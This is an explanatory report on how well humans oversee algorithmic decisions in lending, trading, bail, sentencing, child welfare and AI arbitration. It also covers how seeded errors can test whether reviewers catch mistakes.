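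Assessing individual officers is harder still. If 20 officers each made ten of the 200 loans, an officer whose loans default at the average rate of 12 per cent would have a 28 per cent chance of seeing no defaults among her ten, so a year without defaults is weak evidence of skill.

### Does discretion improve lending?

Costello and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a randomised experiment. The 428 lenders were businesses that supply goods and let their customers pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a credit platform whose neural network predicted late payment and recommended a credit limit for each customer. In December 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit based on their own knowledge.

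Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13 per cent more among lenders with the slider than among the others. These lenders made many small cuts to credit and a few large increases, without extending more credit overall.

The improvement came only from private companies without social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with such accounts, the model did just as well without the extra discretion. This is most likely because staff knew things about obscure customers that weren't in any database. For example, one lender had noted a customer's promise to pay eventually in return for generous initial terms.

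Discretion made late payment worse among customers that many lenders were competing for. But total orders also grew by 68 per cent more for lenders with the slider than for the others. These lenders may have knowingly accepted slower payment to win sales. The model predicted only the risk of late payment, so a lender who also cares about sales can depart from it without making a mistake. An auditor who judged these overrides by late payments alone would count a difference in values as an error.

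The experiment has several weaknesses. Lenders without the slider could also depart from the model, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. The platform did not save the slider movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the gap between the recommended limit and the amount lent.

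Evidence from car loans is less favourable to people. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit than those underwritten by people, and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

The car-loan result seems to contradict Costello and colleagues, who found that people helped most with the customers who were hardest to assess. But the car-loan experiment compared two ways of underwriting and did not test whether people improve on an algorithm's advice. Incentives may also explain part of the difference, because the gap between people and the algorithm was wider at cutoffs where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

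A study of small-business loans in China fits both results. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers improved the profit from an AI's recommendations more when they used soft information (knowledge that is hard to reduce to numbers) and less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the same research, the lender let people decide alone until 2020 and AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then gave the decision back to loan officers, who now receive the AI's recommendation.

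What managers tell their staff also seems to matter. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. A bank could encourage this cheaply, but officers would need enough time to do it.

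### Overseeing a biased AI and a fair one

Lending decisions affect fairness as well as profit. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined whether professionals would resist an AI that discriminates. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played loan applicants. Each was told to imagine receiving a loan of 100 points, which would grow to 300, and decided how many points to pay back.

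Then 705 banking professionals each chose one applicant to lend to from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. They saw the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they chose had repaid more. Another 706 professionals, from human resources, did a similar hiring task.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw ratings from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw ratings from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the last two groups how their AI worked.

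The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and they rated the two as equally fair. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more often.

However, the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI most strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They often departed from the AI's advice, but not selectively enough to remove its discrimination, so automation bias alone does not explain the failure.

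The AI's small influence was enough to affect who was chosen. Across both professions, Italians did worse when the generic AI gave advice. Its bias towards men had a less obvious effect because it was partly offset by the professionals' own tendency to favour women, though the bankers had shown no such tendency when deciding alone. Hospitals and banks can't rely on their staff's biases to offset those of their software.

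The bankers' overrides were also expensive:

| Advice | Average repaid by the applicants they chose | Average if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 points | |
| Generic AI | 109.8 points | 119.8 points |
| Fair AI | 107.2 points | 114.9 points |

Without AI, the bankers in this experiment did no better than chance, and AI advice did not significantly help. They would have lost about 5 points a loan by following the fair AI instead of the generic one, because the fair AI ignored gender and nationality. They lost 10 points a loan by departing from the generic AI, and their lending was no fairer as a result. On these figures, a bank that wants fair lending would do better to change the model than to rely on staff to correct it.

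The figures probably overstate the AI's performance, because Gaudeul and colleagues trained and tested it on the same 528 people. The bankers also saw only six entries about each applicant on a screen, so they could not use the soft information that helped lenders in the field studies.

A fair AI might help a prejudiced reviewer to discriminate. Suppose a woman's true quality is 7 and a man's is 6, and the reviewer picks the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. With an accurate AI, he knows she is only 1 point better, so he always picks the man. Without one he has to guess, and if he rates her at 8 and the man at 5, he picks her. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and found no clear sign of it. The professionals' own preferences had about as much influence with AI advice as without it.

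The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) takes the study as evidence that staff are reluctant to defy their organisation's goals, even discriminatory ones. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that reviewers must be able to override a system without fear of consequences at work. The advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, since the participants had no employer to please. The support comes from follow-up interviews with 13 participants, who generally put their company's interests before fairness. EDPS also calls the tests "field experiments", although the professionals took part online and lent to people playing a game.

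The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend providing it, along with data on their own decisions and biases. Asking staff how much they rely on an AI can't replace this data, because the professionals' answers were not significantly related to how often they had followed the AI.

### The reasons a refused applicant receives

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to notify a refused applicant, generally within 30 days of a complete application. The lender must either state the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Saying she missed the required score is not specific enough.

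Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses both a scoring model and human judgement must explain a refusal with reasons from the stage at which the applicant failed. If the model refuses her, the lender's letter must describe factors that the model scored. If an officer overrides the model's approval, the letter must give the factors that the officer actually considered.

Moreau's "short credit history" would be hard to defend under this rule. But a letter that gave "insufficient income" as the reason could comply without revealing the scanning error, because Regulation B does not require the lender to state the income it used.

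A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants correct errors that come from outside the bank. If the lender relied on a credit agency's report when it refused the application, it must name the agency, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for giving vague reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the closest reason on the regulator's sample form if it was not the real reason. Circulars are guidance, which a later administration can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself.

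### When trades outrun the reviewer

A loan application can wait for an officer to review it, but an automated trading system may send thousands of orders in the time a person would need to read one. People therefore exercise most of their veto in advance, by setting limits that software enforces on every order. They also need a kill switch that cancels all outstanding orders at once.

EU rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, require firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages their systems send. Their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Their software must also disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

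The failure of Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows the danger of setting a limit without enforcing it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 per second. At that average rate, it would have lost about $10 million even if a supervisor had noticed and stopped the fault within one minute.

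According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, the firm had set a 2 million dollar limit on the account that received the unwanted positions, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders, so trading continued far beyond it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When engineers tried to fix the fault, they removed the new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

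Setting a trading limit is a value trade-off, like setting a threshold for loans. A tight limit blocks some profitable trades, and a loose one allows larger losses. A limit also applies equally to foolish and sensible trades of the same size, so someone still has to review the strategy's results afterwards.

### What supervisors would rather see

Some financial regulators now doubt that human review is a good control for AI. Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (May 2026) that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, think it is more important that firms retain overall accountability. Someone senior would then answer for the system's results, whether or not a person had reviewed each decision.

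The evidence from lending partly supports them. The bankers in the European experiment were free to overrule the AI and often did, but this didn't make lending fairer or more profitable. In trading, staff usually can't review each trade anyway.

Guidance on model risk already works largely at this level. Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements to keep a list of their models, make a senior manager responsible for the risk, have independent staff validate the models, and restrict or adjust those that perform poorly. In Singapore, proposed guidelines would make boards and senior management answerable for AI decisions in lending, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*.

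The Basel framework allows individual judgement, but in a narrower role. Human review of ratings should concentrate on "finding and limiting errors associated with known model weaknesses". Banks need written guidance on how to combine a model's results with human judgement, which the European interviewees said they lacked. For corporate loans, the person who approves a rating must not stand to benefit directly from the lending, which is sensible given how incentives affected officers in the car-loan and Chinese studies. A bank that buys its model from a vendor must meet the same standards, even if the vendor keeps the technology secret.

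Accountability at the top still depends on being able to reconstruct individual decisions. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply by the Spanish trade association AEPROSER to a Financial Stability Board consultation, stresses this point to regulators.

Even if a bank keeps good records, a senior manager may never hear of a wrongful refusal. The bank may judge her by profits and default rates, and neither figure includes refused applicants. Supervisors who hold managers accountable for overall results would therefore have to make banks measure wrongful refusals too, for example by rechecking a random sample of refused applications against the original documents.

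## Do judges and officials overrule risk scores well?

Courts never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released, just as lenders never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Judges have more freedom than most credit officers to depart from a risk score, because it is only advice to them, and they often do. In one large US city, most bail judges would have made better decisions by following the score, although a minority did better than the score.

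### How a score reaches the judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing either releases the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool used there, the Public Safety Assessment. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local factors, such as the county's tolerance of risk, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, so it contains most of the value judgement.

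*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the judge receives a fuller report. The report contains two risk scores from 1 to 6, the facts behind them, a recommendation to release or detain, and details the algorithm ignores, such as a description of the charges. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. An auditor who has the report therefore knows most of what the judge knew.

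At sentencing, the judge receives the risk score in a report on the defendant's background. The best-known ruling on such scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high on all three of its ten-point scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

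He lost, but the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors;
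- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

These rules produce a record of reasons, but they don't test whether those reasons actually led to the decision. The sentencing judge later said that without the score, the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the higher court accepted this. An auditor can rerun a model without the score to see whether its output changes, but nobody can check the judge's claim that way. If a high score led another judge to add two years, a reader might not be able to tell from his written reasons.

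Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wanted judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that her court had refused to hear from the company that made COMPAS, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers.

The ruling also cites guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department, which expects its staff to disagree with a risk tool in about 10 per cent of cases. A figure like this can help identify an office where nobody ever disagrees with the tool, but staff who meet it may still be overruling the wrong cases.

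### How often judges depart from the recommendation

The Dane County tool was part of a randomised trial. For each case, chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation, but the researchers had it either way. They could therefore count how often judges "departed" from advice they had never seen. The percentages below come from the case counts in the two studies:

| Share of cases in which the judge departed | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, advice shown | Dane County, advice hidden |
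|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended the lenient option | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| Tool recommended the harsh option | 54% | 48% | 57% |
| All cases | 18% | 24% | 30% |

The city's tool recommends release or detention, while Dane County's recommends a signature bond or cash bail. But judges in both places rejected about half of the harsh recommendations and few of the lenient ones.

The last column shows why a high override rate is not proof of careful review. Judges who had not seen the advice made decisions that differed from it in 30 per cent of cases, and seeing it reduced this by only about 6 percentage points. Most of the overrides were probably decisions the judges would have made without the advice.

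Recommendations can have more influence in borderline cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction itself, and suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision.

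In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. An auditor who saw only the override rate might have wrongly concluded that the judges trusted the tool more or had become less vigilant.

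### What would the detained defendants have done?

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 80, including ten whom the judge jailed. To find out who chose better, a researcher needs to know how those ten would have behaved if released, which cannot be observed. This problem of selective outcomes makes simple comparisons useless. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well and then that every one would have offended, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent.

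They narrowed this range by comparing lenient and strict judges. The city assigns cases to whoever is on duty, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone, her cases show how defendants tend to behave after release, including those a stricter colleague would have jailed.

Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers estimate the misconduct rate under full release by extending the trend across judges with different release rates. In an invented example, judges who release 80 per cent of defendants see misconduct by 12 per cent of those released, and judges who release 90 per cent see 13 per cent. A straight line through these points reaches 14 per cent at full release. Repeating this for defendants below each risk score estimates how the algorithm would have performed at every release rate.

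Researchers can then compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, so that a preference for liberty doesn't count as a mistake. In the real estimates, about 14.7 per cent would miss court or be arrested again if the city released everyone. If it followed the algorithm's recommendations and released just over 80 per cent, the rate among those released would be about 13.8 per cent. A judge who released everyone would look 0.9 percentage points worse than the algorithm, although she had made no error of prediction. She would have accepted more risk in return for more liberty, which is also the effect of raising the threshold.

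### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges had higher misconduct rates than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though the 95 per cent interval for this estimate is wide, from about 41 to 97 per cent.

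The released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent, higher than the estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone were released. Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could therefore lower the rate by releasing all defendants. But total misconduct would rise, because the rate counts only people who were released. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so misconduct occurred in about 13.2 of every 100 cases, compared with 14.7 if everyone were released. For every 100 defendants, releasing everyone would therefore free 17 more people and lead to about 1.5 more cases of misconduct, or one case for every 11 people freed. These estimates are uncertain by a point or two. Estimating the judges' skill cannot settle whether this is a good exchange, because that depends on how the city values liberty.

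The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck alone does not explain their results, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, and no other background clearly predicted performance.

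The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After one released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores.

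A court could use these findings to train judges or to limit some judges' discretion, but it would struggle to identify the right judges. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for this. They are more confident that about one judge in ten beats the algorithm than they are about which judges do.

### A randomised trial with a different result

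Random assignment offers another way around selective outcomes. Suppose a trial has two groups of 1,000 similar defendants, with these invented results:

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 545 | 560 |
| Signature bond, misconduct | 135 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 320 | 300 |

Nobody knows how many of those given cash bail would have behaved well without it, so the total number of false alarms is unknown. But the difference between the groups can still be estimated. Because the groups were random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If 15 more of these people received one when the judge saw the advice, 15 fewer must have received needless cash bail. Misses rose by 5 and false alarms fell by 15, so the advice prevented 10 errors overall.

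Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County. It was the first known real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges, according to an earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Showing judges the advice did not significantly change missed misconduct, needless cash bail or total errors. The judges also did not clearly get better at choosing when to overrule it. The data are interim, covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and cash bail does not always mean detention, because some defendants pay it.

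The researchers also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judges did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judges and made more errors overall.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm to each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison kept the tool's own threshold, and the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judges imposed it in about 25 per cent. A tool could rank defendants better than a judge and still do worse overall if its threshold is too low. In that case, the county should change the threshold before deciding how closely judges should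 follow the tool.

The verdict also depends on value judgements. When the outcome is a new violent crime, the data favour the judges over the tool if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. When the outcome is a missed court date, the bail must be at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those ratios, the data favour neither. The threshold used by the court in the first section implied that a failure on release is three times as bad as a needless detention, which is a ratio of 0.33. That is just below 0.35, so by the court's standard the data on violent crime would favour neither the judges nor the tool.

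The review *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers still know little about how different judges respond to them.

### When judges have more than one goal

The law in the mid-Atlantic city makes judges easier to assess, because it lets them consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Judges may still disagree about which misconduct is worst, so Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with each offence weighted by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges did not appear to be trading accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges were generally fairer too.

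Sentencing is harder to assess because judges may also consider blame, deterrence and rehabilitation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for people convicted of felonies. According to a 2019 version, defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

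When judges departed from the recommendations, they tended to be lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Suppose a 19-year-old burglar has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending and a 40-year-old burglar has a 30 per cent chance. A judge who gives the younger man the shorter sentence may know his risk perfectly well but think his age makes him less to blame, which is a long-standing principle in sentencing. If reoffending is the only measure, she will look incompetent.

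If a judge recorded youth as the reason for a shorter sentence, an auditor could check whether the judge did the same for most young defendants in similar cases, whatever their race or neighbourhood. Without a recorded reason, the auditor can't tell whether the judge applied a consistent principle or predicted risk poorly. Virginia would also have to decide whether it wants judges to shorten sentences because of youth. If it does, it should not expect the full safety benefit estimated by simulating use of the score, because that estimate assumes locking up young people whom the state prefers to spare.

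### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

Officials did better when the score itself was wrong. Staff at a US child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate with the help of a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some incorrect scores, which accidentally created the equivalent of a large set of seeded cases.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score misstated the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had not simply ignored the tool, since their decisions changed after it was introduced.

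They could also notice the fault. The software had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare, but staff could see the correct history in their own data systems, according to the summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Moreau could see the equivalent evidence, the scanned loan form, only by opening a link.

Checking a fact is easier than making a better prediction. A hotline worker who sees four earlier reports of neglect has good reason to distrust a score that counted none of them. To improve on a correctly calculated score, a bail judge has to know something relevant that the formula leaves out and weigh it correctly. The two studies are compatible, and together they suggest giving reviewers the source documents and asking them to check the inputs first.

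That staff were less likely to follow bad scores shows they could distinguish them from good ones to some extent, but it doesn't show that they caught most of the bad ones. The comparison also uses the correctly calculated score as the standard, and that score could be wrong about a particular child.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

Private dispute resolution has gone further than the courts by letting AI draft the whole decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction cases decided without a hearing. Both parties must agree to use it.

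The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes how a case proceeds. The parties submit their claims and evidence, then confirm that the AI system has summarised them accurately. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the documents it used. A trained human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues the final award.

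Having the parties check the summary is the most promising part of this design. The launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), describes the parties as the first level of human oversight. A builder who claimed 25,100 will notice if the summary gives 21,500, and he can object before the error affects the draft.

The arbitrator has full power to change the result, but he reads the draft before forming his own view, so he is exposed to the anchoring described earlier. His review also matters more than a trial judge's, because US courts set aside arbitration awards only on narrow grounds. If the association keeps both the draft and the final award, an auditor could compare them and count the changes. To find out whether the drafts had swayed the arbitrator, the auditor would need a second arbitrator to decide some of the same cases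 without seeing them.

In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the legal scholar Amy Schmitz says it is questionable whether US arbitration law would enforce an award that no human had approved. The association therefore needs a human signature even if the arbitrator makes no changes.

By the spring of 2026, there was no evidence on the quality of awards from the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. An association fact sheet (2025) advertises cost savings of at least 35 per cent and time savings of 20 to 25 per cent, based on documents-only construction cases. However, Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The advertised savings therefore cannot come from its completed awards, and they do not measure whether its drafts are right.

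### India's proposed ban on risk scores

The Supreme Court of India published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) for comment on 3 June. The draft would bar courts from using AI to score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, eligibility for bail, or credibility, and no authority could relax this ban.

The draft otherwise encourages courts to adopt AI for work such as translation, transcription and legal research. Any output on a legal outcome or a sentence would be advisory, and a judge would have to evaluate it independently. The officer who supervises a system could accept, change or reject anything it produces, but would be accountable for the decision and could not use the system's errors or opacity as an excuse.

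Under the draft, each court would keep a register of its AI systems, with their approved purposes, audits and incidents. The systems would be audited at least once a year, and High Courts would publish annual reports on the systems, audit results and incidents. Courts would also have to declare when they use AI in a case. An officer who does not verify an output would have to record why, but no one would have to record whether an officer accepted or rejected an output. A High Court could therefore publish a complete annual report without knowing how many wrong outputs its officers had caught.

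The audits would also be internal, because the draft bars courts from giving source code or datasets to outsiders for an audit. The published text is only a proposal, so it has no results yet.

Showing judges in Dane County a risk score made no clear difference to their accuracy. If Indian judges are similar, the ban on risk scores would do little to reduce their accuracy. But a judge deciding bail still has to predict whether the defendant will flee, and without a score, the court would have no recorded prediction to compare with hers.

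## What evidence would show that a veto and its record work?

The easiest figure to collect about a veto is the override rate. Alone it proves nothing, because it doesn't reveal whether reviewers overruled the right outputs. Suppose two sites each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases. At both, the AI is wrong in 50 cases and the reviewers override 50 outputs:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overruled | 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
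| Right outputs overruled | 10 of 950 | 47 of 950 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 6% |
| False-override rate | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Errors before review | 50 | 50 |
| Errors after review | 10 missed + 10 new = 20 | 47 missed + 47 new = 94 |

Both sites report an override rate of 5 per cent, but review removes more than half of the errors at site A and nearly doubles them at site B. Reviewers at site B did about as well as if they had chosen 50 cases at random. On average, random overrides would have corrected 2.5 errors and introduced 47.5, raising the total from 50 to 95.

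*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI models that write and test software, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. This comparison would expose an idle reviewer, but both sites here would pass it, with 5 per cent overrides and 5 per cent errors. The paper also suggests measuring the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, which would distinguish the two sites.

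In a yes-or-no case, overriding a wrong output removes an error and overriding a right one adds an error. If the AI's error rate is e, the catch rate is c and the false-override rate is f, and all errors are equally bad, review helps only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

When an AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, reviewers correct more errors than they introduce only if their catch rate is more than 19 times their false-override rate. Site A's is 76 times as high. If the vendor improved the AI until it was wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the catch rate would have to be more than 99 times as high. At their old rates, site A's reviewers would then correct 8 of the 10 errors in the next 1,000 cases and introduce about 10 new ones, doing slight harm overall. An organisation therefore has to measure its reviewers again after each major update.

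### Better than the AI, or no worse than the human?

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. One requires the human and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the other requires them to do no worse than the human alone.

The right standard depends on the realistic alternative. Suppose a bank's AI is right in 95 per cent of cases, its officers alone in 85 per cent, and the two together in 91 per cent. If the bank is deciding whether to keep paying for reviewers, the alternative is the AI alone, and the reviewers fail because they raise errors from 50 to 90 per 1,000 cases. If it is deciding whether to give the AI to officers who will still make the decisions, the alternative is the officers alone, and the AI passes because it cuts errors from 150 to 90 per 1,000. The comparison with unaided people also suits a court, which cannot leave the decision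 to a machine.

Each standard can be too easy to meet. When the AI in the heart-sound trial was always wrong, any doctor who got a single recording right did better than the AI. A careless department can easily match its own poor record. An organisation should therefore publish results for the AI alone, people alone, and both together. Gaube and colleagues reserve the word "synergy" for a pair that does better than either the person or the AI alone, and treat it as the most demanding of three kinds of effectiveness. The other two are taking over when the system fails and detecting its errors.

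An average can also understate the value of a reviewer whose main job is to catch breakdowns. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases a month and decides 950 correctly, except in one month a year when a fault cuts that to 500. Reviewers reduce the number of correct decisions to 940 in each normal month but raise it to 700 in the faulty one. Over the year, they lose 110 correct decisions and gain 200. In a test that covered only normal months, the reviewers would appear to do more harm than good, so tests need to include a simulated breakdown as well as scattered errors.

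### Planting known errors

Testers place seeded cases, which have known wrong outputs, among real cases to see whether reviewers catch the errors. If reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about 5 per cent of errors of that kind. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.95^60, or 4.6 per cent. After a perfect score on ten cases, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the same confidence level.

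When a hospital tests its reviewers by planting errors in an AI's output, the result holds only for errors like the planted ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where the tester had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may also find a missing allergy in an AI's patient summary harder to notice than a wrong dose. A hospital that plants only wrong figures would not learn whether its reviewers notice omissions.

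Litvak did not measure false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error, so the test set also needs correct outputs that experts have verified.

Testers can plant wrong outputs in invented or closed cases, with software that blocks any action on them. They should not plant one in a real patient's or defendant's open case, because the reviewer may accept it. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only where this neither impairs the operators' work nor affects individuals. Reviewing 60 invented cases at ten minutes each takes ten hours away from real ones. In an emergency department that could delay treatment, so the hospital should test staff away from the live queue. A court would have to test its judges on written reports, because a fictional defendant can't appear at a hearing,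 and the judges would know it was a test.

Some seeded cases should run to the end of the process, since an override is useless if the refusal letter goes out anyway. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. A bank can do this by having an officer reverse a seeded refusal and checking whether the system cancels the letter.

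### What airports and a crime laboratory have learned

Airports have tested their staff in this way for well over a decade. Software projects pictures of guns, knives or bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the security officer notices them. Many countries require these tests, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, officers who score below a minimum must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work. Officers at the European airport in the study found 88 per cent of the projected threats, and earlier studies reported about 80 to 90 per cent.

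Those scores may overstate how well officers find weapons, because an officer could also raise her score by looking for bad editing. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic. The share was 65 per cent for images of loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent for images of bags. In some of the unrealistic images, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

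The score also leaves out false alarms, which do fairly little harm at an airport. A suspicious bag typically goes for a manual search and a check for traces of explosives, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains. A doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis may do much more harm. Projected images also test whether people spot a threat, not whether they resist a machine's wrong advice.

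Undercover tests at US airports reportedly had a very different result. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites an unnamed source's claim that security failed about 80 per cent of the time. The figure is unofficial, comes from another country and reflects equipment and procedures as well as people, so it can't be compared directly with the 88 per cent. It is still a good reason to try more than one kind of test.

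Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. Officers miss more threats when threats are rare, and projected images keep them in practice. If site A added 60 seeded errors to its 1,000 cases, its reviewers would encounter more than twice as many errors and would probably become more alert. That is a benefit, but the catch rate may fall once the seeding stops.

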